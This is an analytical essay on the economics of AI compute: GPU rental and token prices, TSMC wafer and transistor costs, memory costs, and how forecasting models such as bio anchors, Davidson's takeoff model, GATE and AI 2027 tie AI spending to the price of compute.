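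At $2.74 an hour, a year's rent is about $24,000. After paying for the server, power and building, the owner of a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 can still earn back much of its purchase price in a year.

Renters have gained much less from newer chips than buyers have. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B300 at $10.85 an hour in late November. That is about four times the October transaction price of an H100, and Epoch AI's figures imply that the B300 has nearly four times the peak performance. A renter would therefore get about the same peak performance per dollar from either chip, while a buyer in 2025 got more than twice as much from the newer one. The B300 looks about 20% better value for renters when compared against the H100's advertised rate. During a shortage, companies that already own new chips can keep much of the benefit.

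### The price of AI output kept falling

Kress said that the price of AI output, by contrast, had fallen by nearly 60% per token since May 2026. A company that rents chips for 20% more and charges 60% less per token must sell three times as many tokens per hour of chip time to keep the same ratio of revenue to rent. Better software, smaller models and newer chips can all help it produce more tokens per hour.

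A fall in token prices can be misleading, because some models use far more tokens than others to answer the same question. Gundlach and colleagues therefore calculated what it cost to run whole benchmark tests in science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest price available at the time, and then estimated

log(price of running the test) = a + b × (score, rescaled) + c × time

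The coefficient c measures how fast the price of a given score changes. The estimate uses only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, because a buyer would normally choose among these. Within this group, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. With every model included, it fell only about half as fast. The rate also varied with difficulty. On the science test, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

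To separate the causes, Gundlach and colleagues studied models that anyone can download and run. Many companies can offer the same model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. After also removing the estimated fall in hardware prices, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms, including better training data and more efficient model designs. Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year for hardware is a factor of about 1.5. The two factors multiply to about 4.5 a year, which leaves a smaller role for shrinking profit margins.

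Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because these models grew larger and reasoned more before answering. A user can pay much less than last year for the same quality of answer, but may pay more to keep using the best model.

Cheaper output may have contributed to the higher rents. Kress argued that falling token prices increased the use of AI, which raised demand for chips. The timing fits her explanation, but memory was also making new servers more expensive in the same months, which would have raised the value of installed chips.

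## Can the cost of making chips keep falling?

Transistors used to get much cheaper with each new generation. But from TSMC's 5 nm process of 2020 to its 2 nm process of 2025, the price of a transistor rose roughly in line with inflation. Computing can still become cheaper through better chip design, packaging and memory, or if suppliers accept lower margins, but most of these gains can happen only once.

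### The price of a transistor at 5, 3 and 2 nm

For a given yield, the price of a transistor is the price of the wafer divided by the number of transistors on it. TSMC doesn't publish its wafer prices, so all the figures are unofficial, and customers with large orders pay less. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC could charge up to $45,000 for 1.6nm wafers* lists rumoured prices of $16,000 for a 5 nm wafer, $18,000 to $20,000 for 3 nm and $30,000 for 2 nm. TechNode (2025) gives the same price for 2 nm but puts the average 3 nm wafer at $25,000 to $27,000. The lower 3 nm price dates from the start of production in 2022, and TSMC may have raised it since.

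The gain in density depends on what the chip contains. *TSMC’s 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) found that TSMC's main 3 nm process fits up to 56% more logic into the same area than its 5 nm process. A typical chip gains only about 30%, because it also contains analog circuits and on-chip memory (SRAM), and the SRAM cells did not shrink at all. Moving to 2 nm adds another 15%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*.

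The table combines these prices with the density of a typical chip.

| Process | Wafer price | Density (5 nm = 1) | Price per transistor (5 nm = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nm | $16,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 3 nm, 2022 price | $18,000–20,000 | 1.3 | 87–96 |
| 3 nm, 2025 price | $25,000–27,000 | 1.3 | 120–130 |
| 2 nm | $30,000 | 1.5 | 125 |

The price of a transistor is 30 to 45% higher at 2 nm than at 3 nm if the older 3 nm price is used, but almost the same if the newer one is used. Between 5 nm and 2 nm, a comparison that doesn't depend on the 3 nm price, it rises by 25%, about as much as US consumer prices rose from 2020 to 2025.

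Manufacturing costs fell much more in earlier generations. *ChipletPart*, a 2025 study of how to divide chips into smaller dies, uses figures in which logic shrank about tenfold between 45 nm and 10 nm while the cost of a wafer rose 2.6 times. On these figures, the manufacturing cost of a given logic circuit fell by about 74%, although design costs rose 4.6 times.

Estimates in dollars vary much more than these ratios. The website Live in the Future calculates $1.32 per billion transistors at 5 nm, while Bajarin estimates about $5.40. The lower figure assumes that the densest possible logic covers the whole wafer and every die works. Nvidia's H100, made on a version of the 5 nm process, has 80 billion transistors, and about 65 of its dies fit on a wafer. At $16,000 a wafer, a billion transistors would cost $3.10 if every die worked, and $5.40 if 57% did.

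Bajarin expects the cost to double to about $11 at A16, TSMC's 1.6 nm process, though he considers anything from the high single digits to the low teens plausible. The rumoured price of an A16 wafer is $45,000, and TSMC advertises a density gain of 7 to 10% over 2 nm. On those figures, a transistor would cost 71 to 76% more than at 5 nm. Lower yields could account for the rest of the increase Bajarin expects. He describes a rise as more certain than the exact cost.

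Buyers may still gain from a node with more expensive transistors if those transistors work faster or use less power. TSMC expects an improved version of its 2 nm process to run 18% faster than 3 nm at the same power, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*. If each transistor costs 18% more and does 18% more work, the price of a computation stays the same, and the buyer can fit more computing into a data centre with limited power.

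### TSMC's price and TSMC's cost

Wafer prices have risen faster than the cost of making wafers. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC's average wafer price rose 133% from 2019 to 2025, while the production cost rose 78% (Shilov, *TSMC's average wafer prices increased by over 15% each year since 2019*). Much of both increases reflects a shift to more advanced wafers. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, made this point about prices in January 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Addresses Speculations of a 20% Wafer ASP Increase* (2026). The shift alone does not explain why prices rose faster than costs.

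TSMC (2019) expected a gross margin of 48 to 50% for the last quarter of 2019. For the last quarter of 2026 it expects 65 to 67%, according to *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (Nordqvist, 2026). At the midpoints of these ranges, production costs fall from about 51% of the price to 34%. If the price of a transistor had stayed the same, its production cost would have fallen by a third.

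TSMC's newest process, 2 nm, is less profitable than the company's average. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, 2 nm grew from 3% to 8% of TSMC's wafer revenue, which was the main reason the company's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points. If it was the only reason, the gross margin on 2 nm was about 40%, so a wafer that sold for $30,000 cost TSMC roughly $18,000 to make.

At TSMC's 2019 margin, a 5 nm wafer priced at $16,000 would have cost about $8,200 to make. By a rough comparison that allows for density, a 2 nm transistor currently costs TSMC nearly 50% more to make than a 5 nm transistor did. If the 2 nm margin later reaches 66%, a 2 nm transistor would cost about 16% less than a 5 nm one, or about a third less after inflation. That decline would still be far slower than the 20 to 30% a year of earlier decades.

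AI companies may have to pay for more of this early production. Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Apple-TSMC* that Apple bought more than half of TSMC's early output at every new node from 20 nm until 2 nm, and so paid for much of the work of raising yields. Nvidia mostly used processes one or two generations behind. TSMC designed A16 mainly for high-performance computing, and phone makers are expected to skip it, so AI chips would be made on it without Apple's orders coming first.

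Competition could lower the price of wafers without making them cheaper to produce. TSMC, Samsung and Intel have all started making 2 nm-class chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 18A and TSMC's N2 process nodes compared* cites analysts' estimates of 313 million transistors per square millimetre for TSMC and 238 million for Intel. If TSMC charges $30,000 a wafer and yields are equal, Intel would have to charge less than about $22,800 for its transistors to be cheaper. Kundojjala and colleagues use a price of $18,000 for a later version of Intel's process, which would make its transistors about 21% cheaper than TSMC's, but they also report lower yields for Intel.

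This comparison is uncertain because TrendForce's *Rapidus 2HP Reportedly Surpasses Intel 18A Logic Density* (2025) gives a density of only 236 million for TSMC and 184 million for Intel. TSMC's lead is similar in both sets of figures, so the choice of figures affects the calculated dollar price of a transistor more than the comparison between the two companies.

### Rock's law

Rock's law holds that the cost of building a leading-edge fab doubles every four years. Moore attributed the observation to Arthur Rock, an investor on Intel's board, according to the blog Conversable Economist. ICLE reports that a leading fab cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s, a few billion in the early 2000s, and $10 billion to $20 billion or more by 2025.

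If the cost of a fab rose from $2 billion to $20 billion between 2002 and 2025, it doubled about every seven years, which is slower than Rock's law. But fabs differ in size, so the cost for a given capacity is a better measure. Bajarin estimates that a fab with a capacity of 50,000 wafers a month costs $16 billion at 5 nm and $28 billion to $30 billion at 2 nm, which implies that the cost doubles about every six years.

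Critics of long-run forecasts argue that fab costs can't keep growing faster than the economy. TSMC announced an investment of about $17 billion for its main 5 nm site, or one five-thousandth of world output in 2020. If the cost of a fab doubles every four years and the world economy doubles every 24, a single fab would cost as much as the whole world produces by about 2079. If fab costs double every six years instead, this would happen around 2118.

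The calculation correctly shows that the trend has to end, but it is little help in predicting the next decade. A fab can also cost more because it produces more. Doubling the cost is no obstacle if the new fab makes twice as many transistors and customers want to buy them. The important quantities are the capital cost per transistor and the size of the market.

In Bajarin's figures, the capital cost per transistor rose by 17 to 25% between 5 nm and 2 nm, roughly in line with inflation. The cost of a given wafer capacity rose by 75 to 88%, while density rose by only about 50%. The increase in capital cost per transistor could be much larger. TSMC planned to make more than 80,000 wafers a month at its 5 nm site, which works out at about $10.6 billion for every 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Starting from that figure, capital cost per transistor rose by more than 75%, although the plan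 dates from 2018 and TSMC may have spent more than planned.

Market growth has offset the rising cost so far. The table uses Kundojjala and colleagues' figures for TSMC.

| | 2010 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13 billion | $122 billion | 9.4 times |
| Capital spending | $5.9 billion | $41.4 billion | 7 times |
| Research and development | $1 billion | $8 billion | 8 times |

TSMC's capital spending fell from 45% of revenue to 34%, even though each new node required more expensive machines. This decline overstates how easily the industry absorbed the higher costs, since TSMC also took business from rivals and raised prices. But ICLE finds that US chip companies' combined spending on research and capital stayed close to 30% of sales from 2001 to 2024, even as that spending grew from $28 billion to $119.5 billion.

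Rock's law would therefore become a serious constraint if the market stopped growing. A foundry with constant revenue could afford only 53 to 57% as much wafer capacity at 2 nm as at 5 nm. Higher transistor density would make up for part of the loss, but the same investment would still produce 15 to 20% fewer transistors.

### More research for the same progress

Research costs have grown too. Bloom and his three co-authors found that the effort needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, doubling about every ten years. They measured effort as companies' research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. As a result, research productivity, the progress made per unit of effort, fell by almost 7% a year.

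If effort stopped growing and productivity kept falling at that rate, progress would slow gradually, reaching half its former pace in about ten years. If productivity falls because each improvement makes the next one harder, slower progress would also slow that fall, and the pace would take about 15 years to halve. These estimates are for the number of transistors on a chip, but progress in reducing their cost has already slowed more than that.

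AI could raise research productivity. By Bloom and his co-authors' figures, a tool that permanently doubled each engineer's output would replace about a decade of growth in research effort. After that, effort would have to grow again unless AI kept improving.

The most direct use of AI is in chip design. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to arrange blocks of circuitry on several generations of its TPU, though outside researchers dispute how much it improves on conventional software. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of $725 million for developing a 2 nm chip, though that figure probably covers a family of several chips. If AI halved that cost, a company that sold a million chips would save about $360 on each, or roughly 1% of the price of an Nvidia B200. A company that sold 100,000 would save about $3,600 on each. Cheaper design would therefore help small producers of specialised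 chips much more than it would help Nvidia.

AI is less able to speed up manufacturing research, because engineers must test new processes on real wafers that take months to pass through a fab. TSMC estimated that AI had raised productivity in its fabs by 1 or 2%, a small gain compared with the rise of at least 75% in the cost of capacity since 5 nm. But that estimate covers existing production, so it is weak evidence of how much AI could help design future processes.

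### Gains that don't need cheaper transistors

Much of the recent improvement in AI chips came from using transistors more effectively. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers halves their length three times, which can make a chip up to eight times as fast. But AI models need some precision to work well, and even one-bit numbers, the shortest possible, are only two halvings away, so progress from shortening numbers is nearly exhausted.

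The gains from specialising circuits are also limited. Suppose 40% of a chip's area does the arithmetic an AI model needs, and a new design raises this to 80%. The chip becomes twice as fast with the same number of transistors, but no later design can double the share again. Designers can find further savings when AI models change, for example by adding circuits for a new kind of operation, though those circuits may be useless for the next kind of model.

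A specialised chip needs enough sales to cover the cost of designing it. As AI sales grow, it can become worthwhile to build chips for narrower purposes, even if the cost per transistor stays the same.

*Mozart* (2025), a proposed method for building specialised chips from standard parts, divides a large die into smaller ones, called chiplets. With a defect density of 0.1 per square centimetre, the simplest yield formula predicts that 45% of dies of 8 square centimetres will work, but 67% of dies half that size. Making two small dies instead of one large one would reduce the cost of working silicon by a third. The saving is smaller for chips with spare cores and shrinks as yields improve, and the cost of connecting and packaging the dies offsets part of it. At recent nodes, chiplets also let designers make the SRAM and analog circuits on an older, cheaper process and use the newest one only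 for logic.

Larger packages hold more of these dies close together. Their size is measured against the reticle, the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once. On TSMC's October 2026 earnings call, Wei said the company was mass-producing packages of five times this area and developing versions of nine and 14 times. Data travels shorter distances in a larger package, so the processors spend less time waiting for it. But the silicon is no cheaper, and a single fault late in production can ruin more of it. TSMC is developing a packaging method called CoPoS to control the cost of these larger packages.

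Connecting more processors into one large system works the same way. If the processors spend 40% of their time calculating, better connections and software can make the system at most 2.5 times as productive.

Only new generations of transistors and memory could keep cutting costs many times over, and silicon may not allow many more generations. *The Post-Silicon Semiconductor Era* (2025), a review of carbon nanotube transistors, cites a projection from a 2022 industry roadmap that conventional silicon transistors would reach basic limits between about 2026 and 2028. Chipmakers have already changed the shape of the transistor at 2 nm to get around some of these limits, and TSMC plans to adopt more precise lithography machines in 2030. Nanotubes and other new materials are still far from mass production, so they are unlikely to lower costs this decade.

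### Why AI memory costs more per bit

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same basic memory cells as ordinary DRAM, but a wafer of HBM yields fewer usable bits. Each die needs room for the vertical connections that run through the stack and for circuits that move data quickly. The maker must also thin the dies, join them and test the stack, and a fault in one layer can make the other layers unusable.

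Suppose an HBM die needs 50% more area than an ordinary die with the same capacity, and each of the 12 layers in a stack succeeds 98% of the time. A wafer then holds two-thirds as many bits, and 78% of the stacks work, so the wafer yields 52% as many usable bits. The processed silicon for each usable bit costs 1.9 times as much, before the cost of stacking. Raising the success rate to 99.5% per layer would make each bit 17% cheaper. Stacks with 16 layers would lose more bits unless the success rate per layer improved.

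Experience should therefore lower the cost of stacking, but cheaper memory in the long run also requires more bits per wafer. DRAM is difficult to shrink because each cell must store enough electric charge for the chip to read it. This helps explain why memory prices fell much more slowly from 2011 to 2016 than in the 1980s and 1990s. Memory makers hope to fit more cells on each wafer by building them upwards, as they already do with flash memory. That would help most if they could form many layers at once, since each layer made separately requires more processing steps.

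Another approach is to build DRAM directly above the processor's transistors, among its metal wiring. SemiAnalysis describes a demonstration by TSMC that stored 64 million bits per square millimetre, less than twice the density of modern SRAM. It could replace some of the SRAM, which has stopped shrinking. It is not a substitute for HBM, because the test chip held only 4 million bits and a single B200 has about 1.5 trillion bits of HBM.

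Lower margins could reduce memory prices much sooner than new technology. If Micron's gross margin fell from 86% to 50% and its costs stayed the same, its prices would fall by 72%. Bajarin reports that buyers have already claimed nearly all HBM supply into 2028, so such a fall is unlikely before then. It would also happen only once, and any further declines would have to come from lower production costs.

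### Two views of the years after 2028

Chip costs may fall more slowly once AI spending stops growing quickly. Spending can't grow by 50% a year for long, since AI companies would run out of revenue and investors' money to pay for it. TSMC's investment suggests growth could slow soon. Its capital spending should rise by about 50% in 2026, to between $60 billion and $64 billion. Goldman Sachs forecasts $85 billion for 2027 and $98 billion for 2028, which would be growth of about 37% and then 15%, according to figures cited by 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*.

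On an experience curve, cost falls more slowly once output stops growing. If annual output has been growing by 50% a year for a long time, cumulative output doubles every 1.7 years. With a learning rate of 20%, unit cost falls by 12% a year. If output then stays constant, the next doubling takes three years and the one after that takes six. The yearly fall in cost slows to about 7% and then to less than 4%, even though the industry is producing at its highest rate ever.

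Research would also slow if companies kept spending the same share of revenue on it. Lower precision and other one-off gains would be running out at about the same time. Forecasters who extend the recent trend beyond 2028 therefore assume either that spending keeps growing or that something else replaces these gains.

The opposing view is that most of the benefit from the boom has yet to arrive. Fabs that chipmakers paid for in 2026 will produce most of their output from 2028, and research on new processes takes longer. Today's expensive nodes will also age, and *Too cheap to matter* (2026) describes how older chips become extremely cheap because they come from established fabs that need little or no new investment. A fab that opens in 2028 will have written off most of its machines by about 2033. If AI demand has levelled off by then, its owner could sell wafers at a much lower price and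 still cover its running costs.

Old fabs can lower prices only so far. Their chips use more electricity for each calculation than newer chips do, and their owners have no reason to charge less while demand exceeds supply. Selling cheap wafers from old machines also doesn't fund the next generation. Old fabs could make computing much cheaper for several years without restoring the earlier rate of progress.

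TSMC's previous investment surge gives some evidence of how large the delayed gains might be. The company invested $98 billion from 2019 to 2022, more than in the previous 14 years combined. Its 3 nm and 2 nm processes followed in 2022 and 2025. That should have been enough time for much of the benefit to appear, but the inflation-adjusted price of a transistor did not fall. TSMC's production cost probably fell relative to its price, and both might have risen without the investment. Still, the current expansion will have to lower costs more than the last one did to produce large delayed savings.

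## How do forecasting models link AI spending to the price of compute?

Four forecasting models differ on how AI spending affects the price of compute, and none of them contains an experience curve. In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, the price keeps falling at its usual rate regardless of spending. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, higher spending lowers the price through research. Epoch AI's GATE model includes the same effect, but the price also rises when buyers expand quickly. The AI 2027 forecast counts chips instead of dollars, which implies that extra money pushes the price up.

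### A price that falls with time

Cotra's forecast estimated when someone could afford to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. It multiplied two quantities:

training compute = spending × price-performance

Lennart Heim explains in *Transformative AI and Compute* that Cotra's forecast assumed price-performance would double every 2.5 years, or grow about 32% a year, and level off by 2100 after improving a millionfold. Spending followed a separate path, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Doubling spending in this model exactly doubles the compute, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), because the price doesn't respond to spending. The forecast then adjusted the result for better algorithms.

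Cotra did think about scale when choosing the trend. Heim lists the factors that could make hardware about 144 times better value in 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers spreading research costs over a longer period | 2 |
| Buyers spreading the purchase price over a longer period | 2 |
| Economies of scale, specialisation and further optimisation | 2 |

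A 144-fold improvement in 20 years means a doubling every 2.8 years. The last three factors multiply to eight, or about 40% of the progress on a logarithmic scale. Two of them require chip design to slow down, so that each design stays in use longer. Heim therefore expects hardware to get better first and cheaper later. But Cotra used these factors only to help choose the trend, and the model itself includes neither current nor cumulative production.

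*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, finds that Cotra's forecasts of price-performance and spending were both close. The serious error was in the forecast for algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Compounded over five years, those rates differ by a factor of 65. By comparison, Cotra's price trend gives a fourfold improvement in five years, and Epoch AI's measured rate of 49% a year for 2023 to 2025 would give a sevenfold one.

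Between early 2023 and late 2025, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold and average performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Cotra's trend predicts a 2.1-fold improvement over the same 11 quarters, so performance per dollar was only about 18% higher than the trend predicts. This is weak evidence that spending has no effect on the price, because research and scale may have lowered the price while scarcity raised it. A smooth trend also leaves out setbacks such as the server price increases of 2026.

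Later models use the same shortcut. To project how many large AI models companies will train, Epoch AI used three investment scenarios but the same hardware price-performance in all of them. An interactive forecast, also by Epoch AI, multiplies investment by price-performance and lets users adjust both. Users who raise investment must decide separately whether to change the price. If they leave it unchanged, doubling spending doubles compute. With a short-run supply elasticity of 0.5, doubling spending would increase compute by only 26%.

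### A price that falls with research

Davidson's model replaces the fixed trend with one that depends on research. The funder Coefficient Giving describes it as a simulation of software research, hardware research and growing spending on AI training. The main number for hardware is 5.2, the return to research. According to the GATE documentation by Epoch AI, Davidson estimated it from data on graphics processors from 2006 to 2022. He divided the growth rate of price-performance by the growth rate of cumulative research spending, after inflation. This implies that

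price-performance = constant × (cumulative research spending)^5.2

The formula has the same form as Wright's law, but uses cumulative research spending instead of cumulative chip production. Doubling cumulative research spending multiplies price-performance by 37, so each doubling of price-performance requires 14% more cumulative spending. If the world had already spent $1 trillion on research, the next doubling would cost about $143 billion and the tenth about $470 billion. A growing research budget can sustain progress despite these rising costs.

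The estimate has the same weakness as the transistor curve. Price-performance grew steadily from 2006 to 2022, while cumulative research grew steadily at about 5% a year. The exponent is the first growth rate divided by the second, which assumes that research caused all the progress. If larger production runs and cheaper inputs had caused a third of it, the exponent would be about 3.5 instead of 5.2.

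An error in the exponent affects the forecast more during a boom. If cumulative research grew 20% a year instead of 5%, the part of the forecast's variance that comes from this error would be about 14 times as large, according to the formula from Lafond and colleagues.

Taken literally, the formula also makes price-performance respond too quickly to research spending. If annual spending doubled, cumulative research would grow by nearly 11% that year, and price-performance by 69% instead of 31%. But chipmakers need years to turn research into products, as TSMC's plans for A14 show. Doubling the number of researchers also doesn't double the number of discoveries, since some duplicate each other's work. A realistic forecast therefore needs a delay between research and new chips, and an allowance for duplicated work.

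In Davidson's model, AI also does some of the research. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains that the model divides hardware and software research into many tasks, which AI gradually automates. More compute makes AI more capable and lets researchers run more copies of it. The additional research leads to better chips, so each dollar buys more compute for the next round.

This loop could speed up sharply. If AI did all hardware research, and the amount it did each year rose in proportion to price-performance, then doubling price-performance would double the research done each year. The next doubling would need only 14% more research than the last, so it would take 43% less time. The loop slows when chips approach physical limits, or when research has to wait for something AI can't speed up, such as test wafers passing through a fab.

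In this formula, only research lowers the price, not chip purchases. In practice, chip revenue pays for much of it, so a forecaster has to decide how much of a spending boom goes into research. Davidson notes in a footnote to his *Takeoff speeds report* that strong demand for AI chips could push their price back up, depending on how fast production can grow. He did not analyse how large this effect might be.

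### Hardware research in GATE

*GATE* (2025) simulates how AI could automate work and change the world economy, and includes both a research effect and a cost of expanding quickly. An imaginary planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, and research on hardware and software to make consumption as valuable as possible over time.

Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware can perform. Its yearly growth rate is

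growth of H = θ × H^(−φ) × R^λ × log(Hmax / H) / log(Hmax / H₀)

R is annual spending on hardware research, and λ sets how much extra research speeds up progress. A positive φ makes progress harder as hardware improves. The fraction at the end slows growth as H approaches its physical limit, Hmax, and θ scales the result to match the growth rate at the start of 2025. The default values are:

| Quantity | Default |
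|---|---|
| Starting hardware efficiency (H₀) | 10^18 operations a year per dollar |
| Maximum hardware efficiency (Hmax) | 10^23 operations a year per dollar |
| Starting growth rate | 27.5% a year |
| Return to research (λ/φ) | 5.2 |
| Effect of extra research (λ) | 0.14 |
| Starting research spending | $100 billion a year |

The return of 5.2 comes from Davidson, but the low value of λ makes GATE respond much more slowly. The next table shows what happens if research spending jumps in the first year and then stays at its new level. It treats 27.5% as a continuous growth rate, which matches Epoch AI's doubling time of about 2.5 years.

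| Research spending | Fall in hardware price in the first year | Improvement in price-performance after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion a year | 24% | 11-fold |
| $200 billion a year | 26% | 13-fold |
| $1 trillion a year | 32% | 23-fold |

In GATE, doubling research spending for ten years costs an extra $1 trillion and leaves hardware 19% cheaper at the end than it would otherwise have been. Hardware prices in the model therefore stay close to a fixed trend during the first decade under ordinary changes in research spending.

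The low λ also means that progress hardly depends on growth in research budgets. If research spending stays constant, the growth rate of hardware efficiency falls by only about a quarter in ten years, mostly because of the physical limit. Bloom and his co-authors' figures imply that the rate would halve in 10 to 15 years, so GATE's forecast for the period after a boom is much more optimistic.

λ controls how strongly research spending affects the price, but the evidence for it has little to do with chips. Epoch AI started from an estimate of 0.4 for the chess program Stockfish, the software with the best available data, and multiplied it by 0.35 to allow for research becoming more expensive as demand for it grows. At the resulting value, doubling research would raise the initial growth rate of hardware efficiency by a tenth, but at the documentation's upper value of 1, it would double that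 rate. This range leaves the size of the feedback very uncertain.

The physical limit is also inconsistent with the starting value. The limit is based on the best energy efficiency that conventional chips might reach with 4-bit numbers, but the starting value is based on the H100's speed with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumes that energy use rises with the square of the number's length in bits, so a 16-bit limit would be about 16 times lower. The documentation's range for the limit is wide enough to cover this difference, which would matter more after several decades than in the next few years.

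Cumulative chip production plays no part in hardware efficiency, but cumulative research does. Without the physical limit, the growth equation is equivalent to

H^φ = H₀^φ + φθ × (sum of R^λ over all years since the start)

This equation resembles Davidson's formula, except that a large research budget in one year adds less than the same money spread over several years. The equation has no delay, so research immediately improves the chips on sale. It also has no separate term for research done by AI. AI contributes to hardware research only by making the economy richer, which gives the planner more money to spend on that research.

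### The cost of expanding quickly

GATE keeps track of the world's stock of AI compute, Q, measured in operations a year:

yearly change in Q = I × H − δ × Q

The variable I is what new chips would cost if the industry could expand without difficulty, so I × H is the computing capacity those chips add. The depreciation rate, δ, is 30% a year, based on failures among the 18,688 graphics processors of the Titan supercomputer. Better hardware improves only the new chips, while better software makes the whole stock of chips more productive.

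The planner has to spend more than I because of adjustment costs, the extra costs of expanding quickly:

total spending = Q / (χ × a × H) × ((1 + a × I × H / Q)^χ − 1)

The adjustment timescale, a, is two years by default, and the exponent χ is 4. Total spending divided by I is the factor by which adjustment costs multiply the price of new compute.

| New compute added in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Total spending divided by cost without adjustment |
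|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 30% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 150% | 21 |

At the default starting values, the planner spends $200 billion a year on compute. Doubling that spending buys 26% more new compute and raises its average price by 59%, as a supply elasticity of 0.5 would. The whole effect comes from the price of expansion, because buying more chips doesn't change H.

The price increase fades if spending stays at the higher level, because the stock of compute grows and the same purchase becomes a smaller share of it. Buying as much compute as the world already has costs ten times the basic price, but if the stock were twice as large, the same purchase would cost only 3.8 times the basic price. Earlier purchases therefore make later ones cheaper. This somewhat resembles learning from experience, except that the benefit disappears as old chips wear out and the price never falls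 below the level that research has made possible.

In GATE, faster growth in the stock of compute keeps its price high. Once the stock stops growing, the planner only has to replace the 30% that wears out each year, and the price is 2.3 times the basic cost regardless of the industry's size.

These costs look too steep. According to Epoch AI, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, buyers would need to purchase roughly 150% of the existing stock each year, including replacements, and the formula would make new compute 21 times as expensive as its basic cost. GATE takes that basic cost from the market price of an H100, and buyers in those years paid roughly that price.

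The default values partly hide this problem. At the starting hardware efficiency, the world's stock of AI compute would cost only $10 billion without adjustment costs, which is hard to reconcile with spending of $200 billion a year. Epoch AI had reduced an outside estimate of the stock tenfold because not all of it could be used for AI training. With the original estimate, the formula's price multiple for $200 billion of spending would be about 4 instead of 16. The stock would also grow by only about 25% a year, far more slowly than it actually has.

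The documentation gives limited evidence for the steep costs. The two-year timescale comes from data on 635 fab projects, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that the supply of chips is harder to expand than ordinary capital, which has an exponent of 2. Epoch AI considers exponents of 3 and 5 plausible too, but adding 100% of the existing stock in a year would multiply the price by 4.3 with an exponent of 3 and by 24 with an exponent of 5.

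The documentation also contains an error in one example. For a timescale of one year, an exponent of 2 and an investment equal to the value of the existing stock, it lists a loss to adjustment costs of about 70% of the money invested, but its formula gives about 30%.

In a review published by Epoch AI, the reviewer called the paper's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked for a clearer explanation of the formulas. The reviewer considered GATE's different treatment of hardware and software improvements new and important, but also wanted the model to include taxes, subsidies and other differences between the planner's choices and those of real investors. An optional setting in GATE covers one such difference by letting the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research.

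In another review for Epoch AI, Ryan Greenblatt said GATE models the reinvestment of AI earnings in new fabs better than earlier work. But he doubted it could account for AI changing how quickly people build fabs. GATE keeps the adjustment timescale constant however capable AI becomes. Halving that timescale from two years to one would lower the price multiple for adding 100% of the stock from 10 to 3.8, so this omission could have a much larger effect than doubling hardware research.

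Because GATE uses a planner, it also has no companies that set prices, so it has no markups. But its starting hardware efficiency is based on the price buyers pay for an H100, most of which is Nvidia's gross margin. The model therefore treats that margin as a production cost that only research can reduce, a problem neither review discusses.

GATE also combines processors, memory and packaging into a single stock. In its formula, slower growth always makes new compute cheaper relative to its basic cost, because the industry is under less strain. But a shortage of one component can slow growth and raise prices at the same time.

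### Counting chips instead of dollars

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, starts from physical supply. It counts the world's AI chips in H100 equivalents, so a chip with three times the performance of an H100 counts as three. It expected the total to grow from 10 million to 100 million by the end of 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. This combines two growth rates:

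growth in compute = growth in chip efficiency × growth in chip production

The forecast uses factors of 1.35 for efficiency and 1.65 for production, which multiply to about 2.2. Efficiency here means performance per unit of silicon, not performance per dollar.

To estimate the compute available for one training run, a forecaster also needs the share of the world's chips that the run uses:

training compute = performance per chip × number of chips × share used × training time

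If one company's share of the world's chips grows 1.5-fold a year and training runs don't get longer, training compute grows about 3.3-fold a year. A company that starts with 5% of the chips would reach 100% in a little over seven years, so this growth can't continue indefinitely. Epoch AI reports that the leading AI companies' compute is growing faster than the industry's, so their share has been rising. OpenAI's data-centre capacity, for example, would grow about 2.5-fold a year if it rose from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

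Money has no direct role in these equations. In Cotra's model, twice the spending buys twice the compute. If the number of chips is fixed, twice the spending buys the same compute at twice the price:

price per unit of compute = spending on new chips / compute that the new chips provide

For example, if the compute provided by new chips grows 2.25-fold in a year, the price depends on how fast spending grows.

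| Growth in spending | Change in the price of compute |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | −33% |
| 2.25-fold | 0% |
| 3-fold | +33% |

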